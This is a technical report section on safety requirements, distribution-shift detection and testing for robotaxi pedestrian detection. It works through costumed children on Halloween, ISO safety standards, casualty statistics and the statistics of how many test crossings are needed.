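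Ryan and McDermid propose that developers probe the trained network to find out where it works, translate the gaps into terms a safety engineer can use, and then look for ways to protect the vehicle against each one. Developers would retrain the network only if a gap is serious and no other measure deals with it better, because retraining can move the gaps and force engineers to redo their safety analysis. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible the approach is. Translating the gaps looks like the hardest part, because developers can't easily recreate the conditions for a gap on a test track if nobody can describe them.

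Hawkins partly answers this by specifying both sides of the distinction that Abrecht and colleagues draw. The semantic input space describes the world in human terms, in the format of ISO 34503, and the syntactic input space describes the sensor data, with properties such as image size and resolution. A costumed child belongs to the semantic description, while sensor noise and dead pixels belong to the syntactic one. The syntactic description can also reveal that the developers recorded their training images with a different camera, which a description of streets would not show. Software can reject images with too much noise or too little light before they reach the model, but a sharp, well-exposed picture of the dinosaur or the street art would pass all such checks.

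Hawkins comes closer to what Ryan and McDermid want by adding test results to the process. Developers vary the features in simulation or in the laboratory, find out which ones degrade the model's output, and add detail to the ODD specification accordingly. This would put reflective strips on the list, but only if someone had thought to include them in a test.

### From condition to requirement

Once a condition is on the list, ISO 21448 provides the steps for tracing it to harm. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification that ISO published in 2024, adds steps for AI components in road vehicles. Consider festive lights beside a junction:

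- **Triggering condition:** at night, a green bulb on a balcony appears close to a red traffic signal.
- **Functional insufficiency:** the model identifies signals mainly by the colour of the lamp, because few training images contained other coloured lamps at that height.
- **Unsafe behaviour:** the model reports a green signal, and the taxi enters the junction on red.
- **Harm:** the taxi hits a pedestrian or a crossing car.

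An analyst can also start from the collision and work backwards through a cause tree, which may reveal other causes, such as a lorry that hides the signal.

The next step is to rate the hazard. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) explains the ratings and applies them to a driver-assistance system. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain). Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, adds a rating for exposure, from E1 to E4, and combines the three into a safety integrity level. Level D has the strictest requirements and level A the lightest, and many combinations fall below A.

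In that scheme, a hazard with the worst severity and controllability gets level D at the highest exposure but only level A at the lowest. An analyst could therefore relax the requirements for costumed children by three levels by arguing that Halloween comes once a year. ISO 21448 doesn't allow this. As Abbaspour and colleagues apply it, a developer has to assess the residual risk whenever severity and controllability are both above zero, however rare the situation, and include the rarity in that assessment as a number.

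Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm describe a car that offers hands-off driving on motorways. Its software mistakes a nearby road for the motorway and offers the feature, and the driver accepts. The hazard is rated S2, E2 and C2, which puts it below level A under ISO 26262, but ISO 21448 calls for a residual-risk assessment based on the same S2 and C2 ratings.

The assessment needs a criterion for acceptable risk. One criterion is that the new system must be at least as safe as the one it replaces. Another is that developers must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The developer divides the overall criterion into targets for particular classes of scenario, then writes perception requirements to meet those targets.

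Rabe (2026) notes that ISO 21448 has a process for identifying triggering events but lacks explicit support for managing datasets. Under ISO/PAS 8800, which covers datasets, each dataset requirement must trace to a safety requirement, and each safety requirement on the AI system must trace to either a requirement from the wider vehicle or a possible cause of an insufficiency. Developers must also report any part of the input space where the system fails to meet its requirements. For costumes, that report could be more useful than another requirement, because engineers elsewhere in the project can compensate for a weakness they know about.

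A requirement also has to define what it counts. Abbaspour and colleagues propose that the software should judge correctly at least 99% of the time whether the car is inside its ODD, make no more than one false classification in ten hours, and compute its confidence at least five times a second. If every computation counts as a classification, the software makes at least 180,000 of them in ten hours. The 99% threshold would then permit at least 1,800 errors, while the ten-hour limit permits one. They present their numbers only as a proof of concept, but a real requirement with the same ambiguity could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more.

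### Requirements for detecting a stop sign

Hawkins starts from a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Together with the number of signs the vehicle is likely to encounter over that distance, this gives the permitted chance of missing any one sign. The camera records many frames of each sign as the car approaches, and the decision software can wait for several detections before it acts, so the engineers then work out how many frames need a detection. The car's top speed and its braking in bad conditions determine how early the detections must come. The resulting requirements are:

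- The model detects stop signs on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, the model does not detect one with a probability above 99% per frame.
- The system places each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The limit on false detections guards against phantom braking, for instance at an advertising board. A sign's position matters because the sign may apply only to traffic leaving a motorway, and a car that assigns it to the wrong lane could brake abruptly.

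Hawkins gives no calculation for the 80 metres, but we can roughly check it with the stopping-distance formula of Vassilev and colleagues. With a one-second reaction time, a car can stop within 80 metres at speeds up to about 62 km/h on wet asphalt and 99 km/h on dry. The figure is therefore reasonable for city streets but too short for a fast road in the rain.

The 95% figure is harder to defend on its own. At 48 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in six seconds, and a camera running at 30 frames a second records 180 frames in that time. Missing the sign in nine of those frames hardly matters if they are scattered over the approach. But the requirement, as worded, pools the frames from all signs, so a detector could satisfy it and still miss one sign in twenty in every frame, for example every sign with snow on it.

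Hawkins reduces this problem by also requiring the detector to reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across the listed ranges of rain, fog, glare and the other features. Mean average precision is a combined score for finding objects, avoiding false detections and placing the boxes accurately. Hawkins describes the list of six features as simplified, and it doesn't include snow. The average can still hide poor performance in an unlisted condition, so detection of costumed children needs to be scored separately.

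### A miss rate for costumed children

All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a fleet meets 2,000 relevant crossings each Halloween evening, in which a costumed child crosses in front of a taxi that has to slow down or stop. Its developers have decided to tolerate one harmful failure per 100 years. In that time the fleet would meet 200,000 such crossings, so the tolerated rate is

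1 / (2,000 × 100) = 0.000005, or 5 in a million per crossing.

A miss here means that the perception model fails to report the child in time for the taxi to stop. One bad frame doesn't count. Missing a child need not injure anyone, because the taxi has other safeguards, such as a separate lidar check for any object in its path. If these prevent harm in 99.9% of misses, one miss in 1,000 is harmful, and the allowed miss rate is

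0.000005 / 0.001 = 0.005, or 0.5% per crossing.

This requirement is surprisingly loose for a hazard as serious as hitting a child, since it lets the model miss ten children every Halloween and relies on the safeguards to deal with nearly all of them. The developers would still have to prove by testing that the model meets the 0.5% limit and justify the 99.9% figure in the safety case.

The 99.9% is the weakest number in the calculation. Developers might reach it by combining two safeguards, one that fails in 5% of misses and another that fails in 2%, since 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently of each other and of whatever caused the miss. For example, a parked van can hide a child from both the camera and the lidar, and two models trained on the same recordings may both miss a person in a costume that the recordings don't include.

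Suppose a common cause disables all the safeguards at once in a fraction c of misses, and the safeguards all fail in 0.1% of the remaining misses. The chance that a miss is harmful is then c + (1 − c) × 0.001.

| Common cause (c) | Harmful failures if the model misses 0.5% | Miss rate allowed for one harmful failure in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 100 years | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1 in 9 years | 0.045% |
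| 10% | 1 a year | 0.005% |
| 100% | 10 every Halloween | 0.0005% |

A common cause in just 1% of misses is enough to reach eleven times the tolerance. Developers would need to observe hundreds of misses to notice so small a share, so it would be hard to rule out. They have more to gain from safeguards that work differently from the perception model than from small improvements to the model or the safeguards.

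The calculation has two other weak points. The tolerance applies to the whole fleet, so if the company expands until it meets 20,000 crossings an evening, the allowed miss rate falls from 0.5% to 0.05% without any change in the software. The 0.5% is also an average over costumes, so it is the same whether ten missed children wore different costumes or all wore one popular costume that the model never detects. The second case is much more dangerous for a child who wears that costume.

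### Halloween casualties

A real calculation would need a measured count of how often costumed children cross in front of cars. No such count seems to be public, so the available evidence is about casualties.

*Pedestrian Fatalities Associated With Halloween in the United States* (Staples, Yip and Redelmeier, 2018) compared Halloween evenings from 1975 to 2016 with the same hours one week earlier and one week later. It counted 608 pedestrian deaths on 42 Halloweens and 851 on 84 control evenings, or about 14.5 and 10.1 deaths per evening. The odds ratio was 1.43 (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 1.59). According to Advancing Health's *Pedestrian fatalities increase on Halloween, particularly among children*, the risk for children aged four to eight was ten times as high as on the control evenings, and the worst hours were 5 to 8 p.m. Science Codex's *Halloween brings increased risk of pedestrian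 fatalities* reports that the absolute risk was small and fell from 4.9 to 2.5 deaths per 100 million Americans between the study's first and last decades.

The tenfold increase in deaths probably reflects both more small children on the streets and greater danger to each child. Ten times as many children would raise deaths tenfold even if no child were in more danger than usual. Staples and colleagues had no count of children, so they couldn't separate the two effects. A developer needs to know each one, because the number of children determines how many crossings the fleet meets, while the danger per crossing depends on costumes, behaviour and drivers.

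Newer counts also show more pedestrian deaths on Halloween. The website MoneyGeek found that 45 children died while walking on Halloween between 2010 and 2024, or three a year, according to KDXU's *Here's How Many Pedestrian Kids Die on Halloween in Utah, Nationwide*. No other date had as many. NHTSA's *Children*, a fact sheet from the US road safety agency, records 172 child pedestrian deaths in 2024, or about one every two days. Halloween therefore has roughly six times the toll of an average day, if both counts define children the same way. MoneyGeek put the Halloween increase for pedestrians of all ages at 24%. Staples and colleagues found 43%, but the two may have used different comparison days, so the lower figure isn't good evidence that Halloween has become safer.

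Deaths are too rare to support many conclusions about a single city or state, but crashes are more common. According to the National Law Review's *Halloween Brings 74% More Pedestrian Crashes in Michigan*, the state's police records show an average of 5.4 pedestrian crashes on Halloween evenings from 2021 to 2025, compared with 3.1 on evenings a week before and after. The comparison covers only five Halloweens.

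In *Pediatric Traffic Injuries on Halloween in the United Kingdom* (2021), Hsu, Wiratama and colleagues examined 73,587 child casualties in Britain from 1990 to 2017. Casualties between 5 and 7 p.m. were more frequent on Halloween than on other days. Between 5 and 6 p.m., the odds that a casualty was fatal or serious were 34% higher on Halloween. The evidence for greater severity is weak, because they tested eight separate hours and found a significant effect in only one.

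The day of the week may also matter. The Eno Center cites a 2021 study in which Friday was the most dangerous night for Halloween pedestrians and Saturday the least, but KDXU suggested that a Saturday Halloween in 2026 could increase the danger.

These figures also reflect the behavior of human drivers, including drunk ones. Between 2019 and 2024, 31 pedestrians died in Halloween-night crashes that involved a driver over the alcohol limit, according to New Santa Ana's *Halloween risks go far beyond candy, new research shows*. A robotaxi company that compared its cars with the average driver on that night would therefore set a low standard. Abbaspour and colleagues use a competent human driver as the benchmark, which would exclude drunk drivers.

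## Measuring how far the inputs have moved

Developers can predict from the calendar that streets will look different to a car's cameras in late October, but not by how much. To find out, they use a two-sample test, which compares a set of images from operation with a set from the training data and tests whether both could have come from the same distribution. Because the test compares sets, it can detect that October's streets differ from the training data, but determining whether one particular image is unfamiliar requires a different kind of score.

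### What to compare

A camera image of two million pixels contains six million numbers, three for each pixel. Any visible change alters some of these numbers, but comparing raw pixels makes important changes hard to pick out from unimportant ones. Tilting the camera slightly changes nearly every pixel, while a distant child who fills a box of 40 by 80 pixels takes up 0.16% of the image.

Developers can instead reduce each image to a few statistics, such as average brightness, contrast and sharpness. These take little computation and would reveal darker evenings or a dirty lens, but they don't show what is in the scene. For example, the average brightness hardly changes if a child wears a dinosaur suit instead of a coat.

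Another option is to compare the network's internal features, the numbers its layers compute between the image and the answer. They capture shapes and textures better than pixels do. However, the network learned them from the old data and may have no feature for something that data lacked. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) points out that many images can share one reduced description, so the images can change without changing the description. Averaging features over a whole image also works better for detecting fog than for detecting a small unfamiliar object. Developers could compute features only inside the detector's boxes, but this would leave out any person the detector misses.

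Finally, developers can compare the mix of detected objects, such as the number of children per hour. This can reveal a label shift even when no single picture looks odd. But the counts come from the model whose reliability is in doubt. If twice as many children as usual are out and the model misses half of them, the count stays the same.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the difference between two sets by comparing images in pairs. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) writes it as

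MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(X, X′)] − 2·E[k(X, Y)] + E[k(Y, Y′)]

Here X and X′ are images drawn independently from the old distribution P, and Y and Y′ are drawn the same way from the new distribution Q. E means the average. The function k, called a kernel, gives the similarity of two images. Rabanser and colleagues used k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical images and approaches 0 as they grow further apart.

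The formula adds the average similarity between two old images to that between two new images, then subtracts twice the average similarity between an old image and a new one. If these averages are 0.60, 0.64 and 0.57, then MMD² is 0.60 + 0.64 − 1.14 = 0.10. If old and new images had the same distribution, the three averages would be equal and the result would be zero. With this kernel, only identical distributions give exactly zero.

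*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives an equivalent definition that explains the name. The measure is the largest gap between a function's average over the old images and its average over the new ones, among all functions in a certain class of smooth functions.

With finite samples, the estimate is rarely zero even when nothing has changed. A permutation test shows how large it could be by chance. Developers pool the images, assign the labels "old" and "new" at random, recompute MMD², and repeat this, say, 999 times. If only nine of the random assignments give a value at least as large as the true labels do, the p-value is 10/1,000, or 1%.

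The constant σ determines how close two images must be to count as similar, and a common rule sets it from the median distance between images in the pooled set. MMD is slow to compute on large sets because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images. A thousand old and a thousand new images make about two million pairs, and Rabanser and colleagues ran their MMD tests on no more than 1,000 new images. An MMD² of, say, 0.10 is also hard to interpret without other values from the same data.

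### The classifier test

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes a test whose result is easier to interpret. Developers take equal numbers of old and new images, label each as old or new, and shuffle them. They train a classifier on some of the images to tell old from new, then measure its accuracy on the rest.

If nothing has changed, a classifier's accuracy on n held-out images averages 50%, no better than guessing, with a standard error of √(1/(4n)), or 0.025 for 400 images. A classifier that gets 62% of 400 images right is (0.62 − 0.50)/0.025 = 4.8 standard errors above chance, a result that guessing would produce less than once in a million attempts. Developers can often see what has changed by looking at the images that the classifier most confidently labeled new.

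An accuracy near 50% is harder to interpret because the classifier may be too weak, or the test set too small, to detect a real difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for the chance of detecting one. If the classifier's true accuracy is 52%, a test at the 5% significance level detects the difference about 20% of the time with 400 held-out images and 99% of the time with 10,000.

Rare conditions are much harder to detect. Suppose costumes appear in 1% of the new images and nothing else has changed. Even the best possible classifier would reach only 50.5% accuracy, because the other 99% of the new images look just like old ones. By the same formula, developers would need about 108,000 held-out images for a 95% chance of detecting the change.

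*Failing Loudly* was an early comparison of these methods. Rabanser and colleagues simulated shifts such as noise, rotation and a missing class in datasets of small pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects. The table shows the share of these shifts that each of three methods detected. The first two methods test each number in the description separately and correct for the number of tests. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that this approach did about as well as MMD.

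| What the test used | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Outputs of the model in use | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| A classifier trained to tell old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The model's own outputs worked best for detecting shifts, and they require no extra computation. But when only a tenth of the images had changed, the best method detected 25% of shifts with 100 images and 66% with 10,000. The ranking of methods may not hold for street scenes, which are far larger and more varied than the images tested.

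### Tests that run continuously

A test run every night at the 5% level should produce about 18 false alarms a year. Newer tests avoid this by using each incoming image to bet against the hypothesis that nothing has changed.

*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple test for shift. A small network receives one earlier image and one new image in random order and guesses which is more recent. The test starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by about 1.46 after each correct guess and by 0.54 after each wrong one, so thirteen correct guesses in a row take it past 100. Without a shift, right and wrong guesses are equally likely and the factors average 1, so the stake doesn't tend to grow. A theorem about such fair games then guarantees that the chance of the stake ever reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100.

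Luo and colleagues tried this on a simulated aircraft that used a camera to taxi as day turned to evening. The new test detected the shift in all 100 trials, after 14 images on average. An older betting test, which ranked each image by its distance from earlier ones, took 161 images on average and missed the shift in 34 trials. In 300 trials without a shift, the new test gave two false alarms.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a strict limit on the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm with a weaker guarantee, which only sets a minimum for the average time until the first false alarm. The weaker guarantee allows faster detection. On data from a medical-spending survey, the test detected a harmful change after an average of 102 records under the weaker guarantee and 116 under the strict limit. A fleet operator who can tolerate a false alarm every few years would probably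 prefer the weaker guarantee.

Another choice is whether to add incoming images to the reference set. Adding images from after the change makes later images look normal and weakens the evidence of a shift, as Kuang and Xia (2026) explain in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*. Keeping the reference set fixed avoids this, but Kuang and Xia prove that its size then limits the power of any test that makes no assumptions about the distribution.

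*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) shows where one such limit comes from. Its test tracks one score per image, such as the model's confidence, and ranks it from 0 to 1 among the reference scores. Without a shift, the average rank should be 0.5, but a finite reference set makes that value slightly uncertain. The test therefore deducts an allowance for this error each time it updates its evidence of a shift. With 1,000 reference images and 95% confidence, one standard formula gives an error of up to 0.043. A shift that moves the average rank by less than that produces too little evidence to offset the deductions.

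Liu and colleagues mainly address shifts that come late. An earlier test of this kind gradually loses its stake during quiet months and has to win it back after a shift. Its median delay was roughly nine times as long when the shift came after 4,000 quiet observations. Liu and colleagues' test reserves part of the stake for each possible starting date, and after 4,000 to 8,000 quiet observations it detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier tests. They also prove that the delay of any test with the strict guarantee must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the quiet period.

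Many of these tests require developers to decide in advance what kind of difference to look for. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes monitors that keep revising this choice as data arrive. They were faster than fixed monitors on three datasets, but their false-alarm guarantee is approximate and improves as the calibration set grows. The method is intended for generative AI, so the speed advantage may not carry over to road images.

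### Frames, seasons and cameras

The basic forms of these tests assume that each image adds independent information, which isn't true of video. A car that waits 40 seconds at a red light records 1,200 nearly identical frames at 30 frames a second, and together they contain little more information about the city than one frame would.

The effect on the classifier test can be large. Suppose the 400 held-out images consist of 20 images from each of 20 drives, and the classifier's successes within a drive have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the accuracy is then 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5 times as large, so the 400 images are equivalent to about 38 independent ones. An accuracy of 62% is then only 1.5 standard errors above chance.

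The classifier can also score well by recognising a parked van if frames of it appear in both the training and the held-out images, so developers should keep all frames from each drive on the same side of the split. Luo and colleagues used one random image from each taxi run. Separate drives on the same night still share its weather and events, so even recordings from a thousand cars on one Halloween can provide little information about how Halloweens vary.

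*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports that detectors with thresholds set on shuffled data had false-alarm rates of 68% to 99% on two streams in their natural order. Dependence between observations explained part of this, but real drift in the streams explained more. Setting the thresholds on data in natural order removed the false alarms but left the detectors with almost no power to detect the corruption they were meant to find.

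A real difference may also have a cause other than the one of interest. October images can differ from the training data because the leaves have turned, the service has expanded to a new suburb, or the newer cars have a different camera. In *Diagnosing Concept Drift with Visual Analytics* (2020), a drift measure on weather records rose when a new season began, although nothing was wrong. How a dataset was collected also matters. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) reports that object detectors lose accuracy sharply when they are trained on one dataset and tested on another, even if the score counts only the classes labelled in both.

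Comparing this October with last October removes most of the seasonal difference. Other comparisons isolate other causes.

| Comparison | Roughly the same in both sets | May still differ |
|---|---|---|
| July and October, same cars and streets | Place, camera | Season, festivals |
| Last October and this October, same streets | Season, place | Camera, that year's weather, building work |
| Old and new cameras, same streets and evenings | Season, place, weather | Camera, where it sits on the car |
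| 24 and 31 October, same cars and streets | Season, place, camera | Halloween, that evening's weather, day-to-day traffic |

Comparing one October with another doesn't show whether either resembles the training data. If the training data contain no October images, both Octobers may be equally far from the data, and the comparison will show no change. Developers therefore still have to compare each October with the training set.

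Simulation gives better control. *DRIVE-C* (2026) pairs each artificially degraded driving clip with a clean copy that matches it pixel for pixel, so place, season and camera cannot explain any difference between the two. However, it can cover only the kinds of degradation that somebody chose to simulate.

### Distance is not harm

Even a correctly measured shift may be harmless. A model's average miss rate is the sum, over all conditions, of each condition's frequency multiplied by the miss rate in that condition, and a distance measure captures only the frequencies.

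Suppose a model misses 1% of pedestrians, and autumn leaves appear in 60% of new images but in none of the old ones. The best possible classifier could tell old images from new with 80% accuracy, but if leaves don't affect detection, the miss rate stays at 1%. Suppose instead that one pedestrian in 1,000 wears a new outfit, perhaps with reflective strips like those in Kidd and Spivey's tests, and that the model misses people in this outfit 90% of the time. The best possible classifier would be only 50.05% accurate, so hardly any test would detect the change.

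The average miss rate rises only from 1% to 1.09% in the second case, so developers would see the problem only if they measured the miss rate separately for people who wear the outfit.

Experiments confirm that tests can detect harmless shifts. Rabanser and colleagues trained a model on objects photographed from one side and evaluated it on photographs from the other side. Their tests detected the change, but the model classified the objects as well as before. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021), two standard detectors responded to changes that were irrelevant to a robot's task, while a test based on the robot's performance responded to only 0.1% of them.

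Recent work therefore tests for harm directly. In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) bet on the model's errors, so the stake tends to grow only when the error rate exceeds a tolerated level. Prinster and colleagues reweight the reference data to match the new mix of inputs and raise an alarm if the model's errors still look unusual. When they slightly brightened fewer than half of a set of small photographs, a standard betting test soon raised an alarm, but their method did not. Their method did raise an alarm when they strongly brightened 70% of the photographs.

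Both methods need correct labels, which a robotaxi doesn't receive as it drives. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for them by using a second model to label most of the images and a few true labels to correct for its mistakes. In an experiment with one true label for every 15 unlabelled images, the error rate passed the tolerated level at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 when using only the true labels, and a method without any true labels never raised one. The gain is modest, and the experiment allowed a high false-alarm probability of 25%. The method also tracks the average error since monitoring began, so it would be poor at detecting a single bad night. If the error rate jumped from 1% to 21% for one night after 300 normal ones, the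 average would rise by less than 0.07 percentage points.

Luo and colleagues argue for measuring the inputs because errors can appear suddenly after a gradual change, as when a bolt loosens for months and then falls out. They had a small robot dock by camera and covered a little more of its visual target after each run. Their test raised an alarm at run 21, and the robot first failed at run 30, so monitoring its success rate would have given no warning. This was a single sequence of runs, but it shows how a distance measure can help before any errors occur.

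Distance measures are most useful when labels are missing or late, because developers can use them to choose which images to label first. Rabanser and colleagues propose labelling the images that the classifier most confidently classifies as new, then checking the model's accuracy on those. Developers could do this with a few hundred images on the morning after Halloween. The classifier would probably pick out leaves if they compared the evening's images with July's, but it would be more likely to pick out costumes if they used images of the same streets from a week earlier.

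## Testing performance under each condition

Developers who suspect that a condition causes trouble have to measure how often the model fails in it. They do this with a slice, a subset of the data that shares the condition, such as costumed pedestrians at dusk. As with the rare outfit in the earlier example, an overall score would hide the problem. If a model misses 0.1% of people in 99.9% of its encounters, and 10% in the remaining 0.1%, where the person wears a costume, its average miss rate is only

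0.999 × 0.1% + 0.001 × 10% ≈ 0.11%

The more dangerous of two models can also have the better overall score. If an update lowers the miss rate for ordinary clothes from 0.1% to 0.08% but raises the rate for costumes from 10% to 25%, the average still falls from 0.110% to 0.105%.

In UL Solutions' *SOTIF Analysis of Machine Learning Models in Autonomous vehicles*, the safety engineer Kaushik Madala calls for separate metrics for the factors in the ODD and for attributes of the people in it, such as clothing style and age group.

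Testers can use owners' manuals to help choose which slices to test. Chung-Jen Hsu, in *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, collected the limits of pedestrian detection stated in the manuals of eleven cars from model year 2020. Various manuals mention unusual shapes, oversize clothing, clothing that covers the contour of the body, and people shorter than one metre, all of which could apply to the same pedestrian.

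### How many crossings support a claim

The earlier example allowed the model to miss at most 0.5% of costumed children's crossings. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no miss in n independent crossings is (1 − p)ⁿ. Developers want n to be large enough that a model right at the limit would pass by luck no more than 5% of the time:

0.995ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 598

About 600 crossings without a miss support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 0.005. The number of crossings needed is roughly 3 divided by the limit, which here is 3/0.005 = 600. The 95% is the chance that a model with a miss rate at the limit would fail the test, not the probability that this particular model is good enough.

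Developers need about 950 crossings to tolerate one miss and about 1,260 to tolerate two. They have to choose the plan before testing. If a team sees one miss in the first 600 crossings and then extends the test to 950, a model whose miss rate is right at the limit gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

A good model can also easily fail a small test. A model with a true miss rate of 0.1%, one-fifth of the maximum allowed, has only a 55% chance of completing 600 crossings without a miss and a 76% chance of passing the 950-crossing test.

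Published track tests use far fewer trials. Kidd and Spivey ran at most three per condition, and three successes out of three are compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%. AAA's five runs are compatible with a miss rate of up to 45%. Such tests can expose a car that never brakes for reflective strips, but they have far too few trials to confirm a miss rate of 0.5%.

Small samples also make it hard to compare slices. In track tests, the eleven cars approached an adult mannequin at 40 km/h, and Hsu used Fisher's exact test to check whether each car warned as reliably when the mannequin crossed as when it stood or walked ahead. At night with low beams, one car warned in three of six runs when the mannequin crossed and in all six when it didn't. The p-value was 0.18, so even this large gap could be due to chance. Two other cars gave no warning in any of their 11 runs under the same light, so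 the test showed no inconsistency between the slices.

### What repetition costs

The figure of 600 is for independent crossings. Further crossings in the same costume add less information, as do further images from the same drive. Running the same recording through the model again may add none, because developers can make a model always return the same output for the same input, as UL Solutions notes.

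The loss depends on the correlation ρ between results within a costume. At ρ = 0, one crossing reveals nothing about the next in the same costume, and at ρ = 1, all of a costume's crossings end the same way. With m crossings per costume, the number of equivalent independent crossings is roughly

total crossings / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For 20 crossings per costume and ρ = 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so a test of 600 crossings in 30 costumes gives about as much information as 90 independent crossings.

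| Costumes | Crossings of each | Total | Equivalent independent crossings | Highest miss rate compatible with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 600 | 90 | 3.3% |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 98 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 2 | 600 | 462 | 0.6% |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 600 | 0.5% |

Thirty costumes can't provide more information than 30/0.3 = 100 independent crossings, no matter how many times the team tests each one. It's better to use the budget for more costumes, and they should resemble what children in the city wear, because six hundred costumes from one shop's catalogue may share a fabric or a cut.

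The value of ρ is uncertain. If no crossing ends in a miss, developers cannot estimate it from the results and have to use earlier tests in which the model did fail.

### Choosing combinations

Costumes also combine with light, weather and movement. Five factors with four values each make 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, more than a team can stage on a track. Pairwise testing, a method from software engineering, requires only that every pair of values occurs together in at least one test. Any two factors have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so at least 16 tests are needed, and 16 are enough if the combinations are chosen carefully. Each cell in the table below is one test.

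| | Dinosaur | Sheet ghost | Skeleton | Witch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Day** | dry, walks, hedge | wet, runs, wall | fog, stands, van | smoke, crouches, crowd |
| **Low sun** | wet, stands, crowd | dry, crouches, van | smoke, walks, wall | fog, runs, hedge |
| **Dusk** | fog, crouches, wall | smoke, stands, hedge | dry, runs, crowd | wet, walks, van |
| **Night** | smoke, runs, van | fog, walks, crowd | wet, crouches, hedge | dry, stands, wall |

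Every weather, movement and background occurs once in each row and once in each column, and any two from different factors, such as "wet" and "runs", occur together in exactly one cell. The five factors can be paired in ten ways, each with 16 pairs of values, which makes 160 pairs of values in all. Each test covers ten of these, so no pair is repeated. Real plans are less tidy because some conditions rarely occur together. Low sun rarely shines through thick fog, for example, and if the team drops that test, it needs other tests to cover the pairs among "witch", "runs" and "hedge".

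Pairwise coverage leaves out most combinations of three values. The 16 tests include 160 of the 640. If the model misses a dinosaur only at dusk on a wet road, this plan won't reveal it, because the only test with a dinosaur at dusk is set in fog. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 64 tests.

Testing each pair once also gives little information about the miss rate. Software bugs often appear whenever their trigger is present, but a perception model that misses 10% of crossings in some condition will pass a single test of that condition nine times out of ten. Spreading 600 crossings over the 16 cells gives 150 per costume and about 38 per pair. If the crossings are independent and the model misses none, this supports an upper limit on the miss rate of 2% for each costume and 8% for each pair. Any arrangement covers only the listed factors.

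### Track, road, altered and generated scenes

On a track, developers control the lighting, the costume and the child's path, while the car uses its real sensors and brakes. But track tests involve few runs and tidy surroundings. The tests that Hsu analysed had no other vehicles or stationary objects in the adjacent lanes and no street lighting at night, whereas a residential street on Halloween has parked cars, porch lights and crowds.

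Recorded road data contains real people and clutter, and a team can run every new model on it. However, it includes few costumes, and it can't respond to the software's decisions. If new software brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the remaining frames still show the old approach. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tuned a planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path, and its score on recorded drives rose from 0.698 to 0.809. But when the planner's decisions determined what happened next, its success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1% and its collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. That second test used generated video, so it doesn't measure real driving either.

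Altering real images allows paired comparisons like those in *DRIVE-C*. Developers add glare or a costume to a picture of a person and check whether the model still finds the person. If the model found the person in the original but not in the altered version, the miss must come from the change or from a flaw in how the software drew it.

Generated scenes can cover the widest range of conditions. In February 2026 Waymo announced its World Model, built on Google DeepMind's video-generating model Genie 3. Engineers can describe a scene in words, change the time of day or the weather, and place other road users. The output includes lidar as well as camera images. One published example shows a pedestrian in an inflatable T-rex costume. The announcement includes no figures on whether the company's cars perform the same in generated scenes as in real ones. The generated lidar deserves particular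 scrutiny because Genie 3 learned from ordinary video, and such costumes may be rare in Waymo's own lidar recordings.

### Whether simulated results carry over

A simulated test can miss a failure that occurs on the road, or report one that doesn't. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call these errors false confidence and false alarms in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. Of the 235 studies they reviewed, only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measure: perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study that measures only how realistic the simulated images are can't show whether the test results match those on the road.

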